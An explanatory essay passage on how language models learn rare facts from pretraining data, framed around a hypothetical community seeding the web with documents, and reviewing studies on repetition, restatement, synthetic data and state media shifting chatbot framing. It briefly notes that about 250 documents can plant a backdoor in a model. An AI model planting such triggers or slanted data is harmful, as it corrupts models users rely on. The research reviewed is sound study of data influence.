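The failures fit the account fairly well. The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. Mid-sized models often recalled a real paper but got its year, journal or co-authors wrong. Such a model might recall the Velarin and their valley but give the wrong founding date.

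### What the formula leaves out

Smith and colleagues could not inspect the training text, so the number of scholarly works is only a proxy for its amount. The study is also correlational, and newer models tend to differ from older ones in both size and data quality. All the topics and references were in English, so the formula may not hold for languages with little text online.

Model size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation in scores. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters scored 0.61 and 0.45, and two models from different families with 8 billion parameters scored 0.32 and 0.05.

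The developers of the best closed models do not publish the models' sizes, so nobody can place them on the curve. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored highest in the study, averaging 0.85, but it scored only 0.43 on the topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on that topic, although the published coefficients give closer to 33 trillion. Newer models may already do better on rare topics for reasons other than size.

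The Velarin council can't treat its 2,000 documents as 2,000 scholarly works. A reference is also easier to recall than a date in one respect, because the model can choose the ten papers it remembers best. With those reservations, the formula suggests the scale of the effect. Adding 2,000 documents to 300 existing pages multiplies the total by 7.7, and the ratio stays the same if the filters remove the same share of both groups. Near the middle of the curve, that increase would add about 0.10, a useful but modest improvement.

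### What a single exposure does

Training experiments can show what happens when a model is trained on a fact that appears nowhere else in its data. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued training partly trained versions of Ai2's OLMo models, adding passages about invented subjects such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps. After every step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the right words in test sentences.

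Each exposure produced a small jump in that probability, followed by a decline while the model trained on other text. A model learns the fact only if the jumps come often enough to accumulate. The jumps were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. They were no larger late in pretraining than early, so training on more text does not by itself make a model better at picking up new facts.

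The decline was fast at first and then slowed. If *R* is the fraction of the gain that remains, then between steps *t*₁ and *t*₂ it falls by about

*a* · log₁₀(*t*₂ / *t*₁),

with *a* between 0.14 and 0.26 in the larger model. With *a* at 0.2, the model loses a fifth of the gain between steps 10 and 100 and another fifth between steps 100 and 1,000. Extending these lines to zero implies that the gain would disappear after somewhere between 72 billion and 1.1 trillion further tokens, depending on the kind of test and the stage of training. The researchers followed the decline for only about 6 billion tokens, so these endpoints are uncertain.

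They infer that there is a "learnability threshold", a maximum spacing between exposures beyond which the model forgets each one before the next arrives. If the threshold were 72 billion tokens, a fact would need about 140 evenly spaced exposures in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. If it were 1.1 trillion, nine would be enough. The thirty Velarin mentions would appear about every 330 billion tokens, which is between these two thresholds and could easily be too far apart.

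Batch size, the amount of text a model processes between weight updates, also affects the threshold. When Chang and colleagues cut batch size to a sixteenth, the estimated threshold became dozens of times shorter. Developers of large models generally use large batches, which should help the models retain rare facts.

What a model learns near the end of training has less time to fade. The council can't choose when its documents appear, but a developer may happen to repeat the same facts late in training. For example, Ai2 adds questions and answers based on Wikipedia in midtraining, so a date in Wikipedia could appear again at that stage.

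### Storage and competition

In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, models stored about 2 bits of information per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when trained on each fact 100 times. Most of the experiments varied the wording each time, and a fact counted as stored only to the extent that the model could reproduce it.

Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 100 exposures comes from measuring the total capacity of models they had filled with facts, so it isn't the minimum for learning one fact. A model with spare capacity might store a fact after fewer exposures. Total capacity is also far larger than a small tradition needs. Picking one year out of 200 equally likely ones takes 7.6 bits. A thousand Velarin facts at 10 bits each would fit into about 10,000 parameters, or one seven-millionth of a 70-billion-parameter model.

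The Velarin facts compete with everything else in the corpus for the model's capacity. The 20-fold loss of capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li found when they added junk was for facts with 100 exposures. The loss was only 3-fold at 300 exposures and 1.3-fold at 1,000.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 70 million parameters on a mixture of ordinary web text and biographies of 320,000 invented people. When biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture, the models recalled almost none of the biographical facts. Recall began to climb steadily only when the share passed 30%. Below that threshold, more training barely helped. At a share of 20%, recall was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

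They compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes an item only if it is worth more than whatever else would fit in the space. Suppose a model of size *M* has an average prediction error on web text that includes a term *A*/*M*^α, where *A* and α are constants. One more unit of capacity spent on web text then reduces the error by α*A*/*M*^(α+1). Spending that unit on a particular fact reduces the error in proportion to *f*, the fact's frequency in the corpus. Storing the fact is worthwhile only if *f* exceeds a threshold,

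*f*(threshold) ∝ 1 / *M*^(α+1).

Gu and colleagues measured α at about 0.28, which predicts an exponent of 1.28. Measuring the threshold directly in models of different sizes gave an exponent of 1.15. At that exponent, a model ten times larger could learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could also generally answer most questions correctly about less popular subjects, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views.

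No community will ever supply 30% of a training corpus, but it doesn't need to, because that share covered 320,000 people. The threshold for each fact was roughly one exposure per 100 million tokens. Extrapolating with the measured exponent gives a threshold of about one exposure per 21 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters, and one per 300 billion for a model with 70 billion. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the smaller model would need about 460 exposures of each fact and the larger about 33.

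This is a very rough extrapolation from a tiny model, and it becomes implausible if taken much further. At a trillion parameters, it would imply that a model needs fewer than two exposures to learn a fact, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek V4 Pro's weak score on its rarest topic. Real text also varies more than the biographies did. Gu and colleagues expect the shift from ignorance to knowledge to be less abrupt with real text, because different facts will have different thresholds.

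The same study found that teaching fewer facts can work better. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing from a larger set of 1.28 million biographies that made up 30% of the training mixture. When the researchers discarded half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, recall rose to 37%. The council couldn't get this benefit by deleting documents, because the remaining ones would not become any more common on the web. But it could state twenty important facts in many documents instead of recording ten thousand details once each.

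### Copies or share of the corpus?

A council can count the documents it has published, but it can't know how large the next training corpus will be. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of copies or the size of the corpus affects memorisation, using open models built for the purpose. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training data, with each text appearing between 1 and 256 times. They trained models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with the same inserted texts and numbers of copies.

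The models memorised less from the larger corpus on nearly every test, so the copies' share of the corpus matters as well as their number. The experiment used only two corpus sizes, which is too few to show that recall depends on share alone. Backdoors (planted behaviours that appear only with a particular trigger) may be an exception, since about 250 documents have been enough to create one in corpora of quite different sizes.

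Timing also had a strong effect. The finished models had not memorised the texts when the researchers inserted them only during the first quarter of training. They memorised more when the texts appeared only during the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Wei and colleagues, who were concerned with privacy and copyright, recommend placing sensitive text early and diluting it in a large corpus. A community that wants a model to remember it would hope for its texts to appear late and be less diluted.

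A single insertion raised scores on one set of trivia questions in models trained on 100 billion tokens. With 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on that corpus could fill in a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name, which is closer to what a schoolteacher would type when asking about the Velarin. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is also the same share as 1,600 copies in 10 trillion.

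The models also learned some kinds of detail from a biography better than others, so a model that learns from a sermon what the salt-water ritual means may still not learn the date in the next paragraph.

Another experiment adjusted the number of exposures according to how well the model was learning. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, some of which described invented subjects. After every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the invented facts and raised or lowered their frequency to keep learning on schedule. The program used 26 million tokens about the invented subjects in total, or about one in every 8,000 training tokens, and the trained model answered 25% of the questions about those subjects correctly.

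Those tokens covered the whole set of invented facts, so we can't tell from them how many tokens each fact needs. Still, the whole Velarin release would make up only one in every five million tokens of a 10-trillion-token corpus, and a model as small as this one would probably not learn much from it.

The same training run included a simpler test of repetition. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained the model on the answers to some benchmark questions and measured how much its accuracy on those questions increased. Four repetitions raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and 144 raised it by 19.

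### Larger models and larger corpora

Models and corpora have both been growing, with opposite effects on how well a model recalls facts about a small community. A larger model learns more from each exposure to a fact and has the capacity to store rarer facts. A larger corpus spaces those exposures further apart, unless text about the community grows at the same rate.

The exponent of 1.15 suggests, as a rough estimate, that enlarging the model slightly more than offsets the dilution from enlarging the corpus by the same factor. Suppose a developer makes both ten times larger. The exposures are then ten times further apart, but the model can learn facts 14 times rarer, so it needs about 30% fewer exposures than before. If only the corpus grows, the model needs ten times as many. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers make the best use of computing power by enlarging models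 and corpora together. Under that rule, a model should become slightly more likely to recall facts from a community's fixed number of documents as developers scale up.

Developers often train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because the resulting models are cheap to run and still perform well. The Llama 3 models, for example, including one with only 8 billion parameters, were trained on 15 trillion tokens. Such small models are the worst case for the Velarin, because they have little capacity and the community's documents make up a very small share of their training text. They also appeal to companies that offer free chatbots or run models on phones. The council might find that a company's expensive model can give the founding date while its free version cannot.

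Many frontier models now use a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters take part in each prediction. This seems to reduce recall of rare facts only slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in storage capacity, although it used less than 9% of its parameters at a time. Smith and colleagues found that recall rose with the total number of parameters in both mixture-of-experts and dense models, but the mixture-of-experts models did somewhat worse than dense models of the same total size.

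For a model with around 70 billion parameters, a few dozen to a few hundred exposures is a reasonable planning figure for one uncontested fact, with a large margin of error. The council would need to publish more documents than that because filters will remove some. If about 14% of its clear English documents get through, as in the estimate from the simulated pipeline, thirty exposures would take about 220 published documents that state the date, and a hundred would take about 740. The wording should vary across documents, since this seems to help the model.

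### Quoting, stating and recognising

Some communities want a model to quote a prayer exactly, which is harder than giving a date. von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 103 billion tokens that included book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times. They gave the model 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated its chance of producing the next 32 exactly. That chance was at least one in a thousand for only about 1% of the passages tested. Further repetitions brought diminishing returns, and the model did better at the beginning of an excerpt than in the middle. A model might therefore start a Velarin litany correctly and then get later lines wrong.

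Models can recognise a fact more easily than they can state it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) further trained eight open models on invented facts in subjects such as medicine and religion. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce the answer. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state the invented ones much faster than the ability to recognise them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which differ in how much people write about them.

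The council should therefore ask a model "When did the first Velarin congregation meet?" and "Did the first Velarin congregation meet in 1874?", then repeat the second question with wrong years. A model that fails the first question but reliably picks out 1874 has probably learned something from the documents, and a larger successor might state the date.

Most of these experiments used facts that nothing else in the corpus contradicted, but some web pages contradict the Velarin date of 1874. If the 300 existing pages survived the simulated pipeline at the same rate as ordinary web text, about twenty would reach the model, and most of those that give a date would give 1891. Thirty mentions of 1874 would outnumber them, but the model would still be trained on both dates.

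In a similar test, Davidson and colleagues trained models until they had learned a fact, then replaced the answer in all the training sentences and continued training. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but they often still accepted the old one as correct too. Such a model might answer 1874 to one user and then agree with another who suggests 1891.

The researchers point out that the new sentences contained no correction of the old answer. Repeating 1874 alone may therefore leave 1891 in place. The council's documents could give both dates together, explaining that the congregation first met in 1874 and that the clergyman first described it in print in 1891.

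## Is it better to repeat a text or to restate it?

A community can raise the number of exposures to a fact by posting the same text in more places, by rewording it, or by explaining its content again for another purpose. Here is one sentence from the Velarin catechism in all three forms:

- Copy: "Every autumn Velarin families wash their doorsteps with salt water to cancel old debts."
- Paraphrase: "Each autumn, Velarin households clean their front steps with brine so that past debts lapse."
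- Restatement: "Why did my Velarin neighbour wash her doorstep with salt water last October? It's how Velarin families drop old debts and grudges, so she probably considers your argument about the fence settled."

A restatement is a new document that explains the same knowledge in another form or context. The one above answers a question and applies the ritual's meaning to a quarrel that the catechism never mentions. Experiments generally find that models with several billion parameters learn more from restatements than from the same amount of copied or paraphrased text. Copies are still better for teaching exact wording.

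### What repetition adds

Developers remove most copies before training, but they deliberately repeat the pages they rate highly. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of this repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by training more than 400 models, some on the same text hundreds of times. Repeating text a few times worked almost as well as using new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times had a prediction error only 0.5% higher than one that went through 178 billion different tokens once.

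Their formula gives the amount of new text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

*D′* = *U* + *U* · *R*\* · (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*)),

where *U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R*\* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Seven passes, the most that Ai2 allows for a web page, are worth about six times the original amount of new text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16 times.

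These figures measure how well a model predicts text in general after training on a corpus that the researchers repeated in full. The council can't use them to work out how many copies of one page would teach a model the date 1874. A model can also become very good at predicting a page without being able to answer questions about it.

### Why a model can store a fact and still fail to answer

In an earlier experiment in their series, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small model on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving facts such as the person's birth date, university and employer, always in the same order. After hundreds of passes the model could continue the biographies almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half, where it got only 9.7% of the answers right.

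The score rose to 96.6% with five biographies per person, each with different wording and a different sentence order. Rewording alone raised it only to 41%, and shuffling the same sentences into five different orders raised it to 70%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one version per person, the classifiers could identify the employer only 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where they were right nearly 100% of the time. The model had learned to predict the employer from everything that came before it, including the birth date and university. A question gives only the person's name, which wasn't enough for the model to recall the employer. When the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could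 identify nearly every fact as soon as the person's name appeared.

The Velarin could have the same problem if every page gives the year the first congregation met, 1874, in one standard paragraph, after the same sentences about the valley and its mills. A model might complete that paragraph correctly and still fail to answer a teacher who asks when the first congregation met.

This failure is probably less severe in large commercial models, because training on varied forms of some facts can help a model recall others. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, the model also answered better about everyone else. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found a similar effect. A model trained on facts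 written only as statements never produced them in list form. When 5% of the facts also appeared in forms that request an answer, the model produced 38% of the other facts in list form. Extra paraphrased statements raised the figure to only 0.3%.

A commercial model has already trained on huge numbers of questions and varied descriptions of other subjects, so it should be able to answer some questions about a Velarin fact that appeared in its training data only as a statement. It still needs enough variety in that data to connect the fact with the Velarin.

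Variety can also slow learning. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) trained a tiny model on 100 artificial facts in up to ten kinds of context, with about the same number of exposures to each fact. The model often failed on facts in new contexts if it had seen them in only one or two kinds, however long it trained. Facts seen in nine kinds took longer to learn but eventually did best, while moderate variety worked best when training was short. For a fact with few exposures, several clear contexts may therefore work better than a different one every time, although a model this small is weak evidence about a frontier one.

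### Restating compared with paraphrasing

Biographies are simple, whereas a document about a ritual or a theological dispute contains ideas that depend on one another. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested material closer to this, using twelve computer science papers, twelve American court opinions and twelve medical case reports. All were published after the training data cutoff for OLMo 2, Ai2's earlier model family, and a search of that data found no trace of them.

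Language models then paraphrased each document and restated it as textbook chapters, blog posts, and questions and answers. Lee and colleagues added this material to ordinary training text for 100 steps. They gave every version of the experiment the same number of tokens about the documents, so a model given restatements got fewer repetitions of the originals, or none.

They tested the models with multiple-choice questions and fill-in tests. The multiple-choice questions covered facts stated in the originals and inferences that required combining those facts. The fill-in tests measured the probability that a model gave to the exact words missing from the end of a sentence. The results below come from the setting closest to real pretraining, in which the researchers resumed training a 7-billion-parameter model with its original data, settings and large batches.

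| Text added to training | Factual questions | Inference questions | Factual fill-in (log probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.343 | 0.413 | −16.30 |
| Originals only | 0.372 | 0.421 | −10.00 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 0.375 | 0.417 | −10.33 |
| Originals, paraphrases and restatements | 0.403 | 0.492 | −9.56 |
| Restatements only | 0.423 | 0.509 | −11.99 |

Training on restatements alone raised factual accuracy by 8 percentage points, compared with about 3 for copies of the originals. This is surprising because the researchers drew the factual questions from sentences in the originals. On inference questions, copies and paraphrases barely helped, while restatements alone raised accuracy by almost 10 points. There were only 322 inference questions, so the difference between the last two rows is five or six questions and may be chance. The advantage of restatements over copies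 is about 28 questions.

Restatements alone did worse than copies on the factual fill-in test. On a typical item, the model trained on restatements gave the exact words about one-seventh of the probability that the model trained on copies did (a difference of 1.99 in log probability). The restatements contained a third of the exact target phrases, compared with 70% for the originals. Adding restatements while keeping the originals gave the best score. For the Velarin, restatements should help a model explain the doorstep ritual, but a litany that people want quoted exactly still has to appear word for word.

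Restatements gave the 1-billion-parameter model little advantage, but they began to help at 7 billion parameters and helped more at 13 and 32 billion. Adding them also improved multiple-choice scores in five models from other families or generations, by 1.2 to 3.3 points on factual questions and 0.3 to 5.9 points on inference questions. Frontier models are larger, so the trend is encouraging for the council, though nobody has tested it at that scale.

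Paraphrasing helped mainly when batches were small. With a batch size of 64, scores on inference rose for about 20 exposures to the original texts, then fell sharply as the model overfitted. With nine paraphrases, scores kept rising until about 40 exposures. In larger batches, repeating the originals worked nearly as well as paraphrasing them, probably because the additional ordinary text also prevented overfitting. This may explain why Allen-Zhu and Li, who used small batches, found large gains from rewording, while Chang and colleagues, who used very large ones, found that rewording hurt factual learning. Developers generally use large batches, so thirty mentions of 1874 that differ only in wording may be little better than thirty copies.

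The experiment has an important limitation for seeding. The documents appeared at each of the 100 steps, and the tests came at the end. In a real corpus, thousands of steps might separate two Velarin pages, giving the model time to forget.

There is some evidence that models also remember varied material for longer. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes teaching a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts one after another. After the last one, the model answered 2.9% of questions about the earlier facts correctly if it had trained on repeated statements, and 36.8% if it had trained on varied examples. Even with varied examples, it had lost most of what it was taught.

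### Expanding a small corpus

Publishing facts in varied prose may teach a model more than publishing them as a concise list. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) generated structured fact sheets about invented events and turned them into news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and social media feeds. Models trained on the fact sheets memorised them almost completely but gained less on multiple-choice questions than models trained on the varied documents.

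The comparison isn't entirely fair to the fact sheets, because there were fewer of them and the models trained on them more often. Models trained on the prose also improved on questions about events they had never encountered, so they must have learned some general patterns in the invented material. The council can still publish a timeline for human readers, but it shouldn't rely on it to teach a model.

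*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) used a corpus about the size of the Velarin release, with 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. Its method, EntiGraph, uses a language model to list the people, places and concepts in a document, then to write about how two or three of them are related in that document. A history that mentions twenty such items has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a short text can produce a lot of varied material.

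EntiGraph expanded the corpus to 455 million tokens. Continued training on this corpus raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the books from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original text alone made the model slightly worse, and repeated rephrasing helped much less than EntiGraph. A model that could look up the relevant passages scored 60.4%, so the expanded training provided about 80% of the gain available from retrieval.

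Their mathematical account treats knowledge as a network of links. Suppose an elder's interview connects the salt water with quarrels over irrigation, and the valley history connects those quarrels with a drought. A restatement can connect the salt water with the drought directly. After *t* generated texts, the share of all possible links that the model knows is roughly

*p* + *C* · [1 − Σ *μ*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ)^*t*].

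Here *p* is the share that the source states outright, and *C* is approximately the further share that follows from chains of stated links. Some of these implied links are easier to fill in than others, so they are divided into groups. Group *k* makes up a fraction *μ*ₖ of the implied links, and each link in it has a chance *a*ₖ of being filled in by any one new text. Progress is quick at first, slows once mostly remote links are left, and then stops. Restating only rearranges what the documents contain, so it can't recover anything that the elders never told anyone.

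In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let a model choose how to study each document, such as by building a timeline, inventing an analogy or quizzing itself, and used the results as training text. They tested this method on obscure questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. An 8-billion-parameter model answered 7% correctly before further training, 16% after repeated training on the relevant articles, 26% after training on paraphrases and 48% after training on generated questions and answers. With Active Reading it reached 66%, about the same as when the researchers gave it the articles to consult. The gains from paraphrasing levelled off quickly as the researchers generated more text.

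Adding material from 16 times as many articles substantially reduced recall. Raising the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch changes the weights, and mixing in more ordinary text restored it. The target articles then made up only 2.5% of the training mixture.

Researchers have also used this approach on official documents. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) describes turning 178 Brazilian clinical guidelines into 17,800 documents, including rewritten guidelines, encyclopedia-style articles, and questions and answers. The corpus grew from 5.4 million to about 70 million tokens.

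Unlike all of these teams, the Velarin council does not control the training. An expansion on the Brazilian scale would turn its 2 million tokens into about 26 million, or one token in 385,000 in a corpus of 10 trillion. Restating makes each token more useful, but the text would still be a very small part of the corpus.

### From an archive to a subject people write about

A model should learn more from an archive that people discuss, teach from and answer questions about than from one that ten websites mirror. Well-known subjects get such writing without anyone planning it. For example, people write tutorials, blog posts and forum answers about important research papers. The Velarin sermons have no such writing about them, so the council would have to encourage it.

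It could ask a local teacher to publish a lesson on the salt-water ritual and a historian to write about the congregation of 1874 in a regional journal. A walking guide could give the date beside a description of the first meeting place, and a page of readers' questions could explain why many books give 1891. These pages would be useful even if no model ever trained on them. They would also put the date in several contexts, which would give a model a better chance of connecting it with the Velarin.

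Some of the benefit depends on the wording of individual sentences. Repeating a person's full name instead of using "he" or "she" helped Allen-Zhu and Li's model connect facts with that person. "The first Velarin congregation met in 1874" should therefore work better than "It first met in 1874" halfway down a page. Varying the order of the facts should also help.

Background material can also help, but it takes effort to write. Lee and colleagues found that textbook chapters on the knowledge a document assumes helped models learn from the document. For the same total amount of text, though, the chapters did not consistently help more than further paraphrases of the document itself. A page on the valley's system of debts would be worthwhile if outsiders need it to understand the ritual, but a general history of salt would probably be a distraction.

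Most of the evidence for restatements comes from machine-written text. Lee and colleagues repeated their test with human-written explanations from the web and again found that the benefit grew with model size, but they had such explanations for only two documents. It is therefore plausible that lessons and guides written by people also help, but this has had little testing.

### Errors and spam

Having a chatbot write the lessons, guides and answers would save work, but one objection is that it will add mistakes. *It's All Training* criticises EntiGraph and Active Reading for not checking the generated text against its source, since a model can learn the errors it trains on.

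Yang and colleagues anticipated the problem and gave the generator the source document each time. They also asked the trained models to summarize the books from memory and used GPT-4 to check each claim. When asked for more detail, the model trained on EntiGraph's text gave more of the important points with only a small rise in false claims, while the model trained on the original text mostly added false claims. In a smaller comparison, EntiGraph also led to fewer false claims than rephrasing did. Training on imperfect restatements can therefore make a model more accurate overall.

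That average may hide the errors that matter most to a small tradition. Lee and colleagues tried eleven generator set-ups and found that a generator's own knowledge of the subject made no clear difference to how well models learned from its restatements. They warn that this may not hold in highly specialised fields, where the generator might not understand the source well. Here too, the Velarin risk having unchecked pages repeat the outsiders' story about evil spirits.

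Developers can reduce such errors by keeping generated text tied to source passages, as Pleias did for SYNTH. *It's All Training* tested the 600-million-parameter SYNTH model on subjects from the articles behind its training text. Of the model's claims that those articles could confirm or contradict, they confirmed 79%. The figure for Qwen3-0.6B, a web-trained model of about the same size, was 66%, although the two models also differed in other ways. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes another safeguard, which is to reward the generator during training for staying faithful to the source.

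Better checking does less to answer the spam objection. EntiGraph expanded its corpus 350-fold. At that rate, the Velarin release would grow to the equivalent of 700,000 documents, almost none of which anyone would want to read. Deduplication would miss many of them because good restatements share few word sequences. A developer who noticed so many restatements might reasonably exclude the whole site, including the genuine sermons.

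Publishing on that scale would also be a poor use of the council's time. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the amount of text again, so the early restatements improved accuracy far more per page than the later ones. Developers can produce restatements in bulk privately. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a set of 486 billion tokens made by rephrasing web text. The council can provide developers with accurate originals, an open licence and a few dozen restatements that a knowledgeable Velarin has checked and that people would want to read.

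## Can published text change framing as well as recall?

A model could learn the facts the council publishes and still describe the Velarin as a superstitious sect. The strongest evidence that published text can also change framing concerns text published by the Chinese state, which has far more resources than the Velarin council.

In *State media control influences large language models*, a 2026 paper in Nature, Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies of how government control of the media affects what chatbots write about governments. They focused on China because its Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, which lets researchers trace wording from the government to the press and then into training data.

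### State media in the training data

Waight and colleagues started with about 423,000 news articles that they attributed to government scripts, and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. They counted two documents as a match if the documents shared so many five-word sequences that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third.

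About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The comparison is a little uneven because it counts state wording on any website but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia. When the researchers searched the corpus for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, state media still had 12 times as many matches.

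A model's framing of a subject probably depends more on the text about that subject than on the corpus as a whole. Among documents that mentioned particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, between 3% and 24% matched state media. For documents about football or the weather, the rate was close to the average.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the others were ordinary web pages that contained some state wording among other material. Duplicates had already been removed from CulturaX, but a page that quotes a few sentences isn't a duplicate. Ai2's extra pass for long repeated passages would probably catch more. The council could benefit in the same way if teachers, journalists and walking guides quote its explanation of the ritual on their own pages.

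The training data of commercial models are secret, so the researchers tested those models indirectly, by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models had therefore probably trained on the state's wording.

### What 6,400 articles did to a small model

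Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes answers by continuing the pretraining of three copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model with very little Chinese in its original data. The first copy trained on scripted news. The second trained on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. The third trained on Chinese web pages with no detectable state wording. All three then received the same English instruction training, which taught them to answer questions.

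The researchers asked each model 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a base model that had received only the instruction training, and judged which was more favourable to the Chinese government. The model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%.

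The unscripted articles and the ordinary web pages also made answers more favourable, though to a lesser degree, so some of the 80% comes from training on Chinese text in general. The difference between scripted and unscripted news is better evidence that the state's wording matters, because both came from controlled newspapers and covered similar subjects.

The base model and the model trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes to "Is China an autocracy?" The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described China's political system as a hybrid. The model trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy". That answer used the state's vocabulary and treated a disputed question as settled, so the model's framing had changed along with its tone.

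The 6,400 training examples had at most 512 tokens each, or at most 3.3 million in total, compared with 2 million in the whole Velarin release. But the experiment is much less encouraging for the council than these similar sizes suggest, because the model trained only on these examples during that stage. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same articles would make up about one token in three million.

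One of the journal's anonymous referees raised a similar objection. The referee wrote that commercial models train on propaganda mixed with neutral and opposing text, so training a model almost entirely on propaganda shows little about them. The researchers agreed that the experiment could only suggest a mechanism, but pointed out that state wording makes up more than a small fraction of the text on sensitive subjects. They also acknowledge that the articles came late in the model's training, when new text tends to have more influence.

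The effect also appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. It was weaker when they translated the instruction training data into Chinese, so later training in the language of the question can offset some of what a model learned from the articles. The effect carried over unevenly to other languages, with the largest shifts on questions in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese.

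### Commercial models and 37 countries

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, their answers should be more favourable to China's government when people ask in Chinese. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, about what chance would produce.

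The researchers also had GPT-4o judge answers from OpenAI's models and Claude Opus judge answers from Anthropic's. In both families, the larger model showed a bigger difference. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 84.0% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and in 88.2% for Claude Opus and 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. The pattern also appeared with questions that users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

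The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. This concentration lets researchers assume that most text in Turkmen, for example, comes from media that Turkmenistan's government controls. In countries with little press freedom, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In countries with a free press, answers in the two languages differed little, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable.

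These audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the phrase test, the comparison of Chinese with English and the international audit on newer models, and published the results on a companion website. The main findings held. Across 38 countries, press freedom was negatively correlated with favourability in the national language (−0.89). The newer models also completed state media phrases much more often than the older ones.

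### Other explanations

Writers in a language may praise their own country without any government telling them to. This explanation fits the finding that ordinary Chinese web pages also made Llama 2's answers more favourable, but it doesn't easily explain why scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news, or why the international pattern follows press freedom.

The pattern could also come from the English answers, if English-language text is especially harsh about countries with little press freedom. Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English, and the results were consistent except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the comparison language. When they asked about the United States and China in each national language, the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared, so it seems to be specific to questions about a country's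 own government.

Developers may also post-train their models less thoroughly in some languages than in others, which would leave more of the original slant in place. Nobody outside the companies can rule this out. The developer matters too. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, whether they were in Chinese or English.

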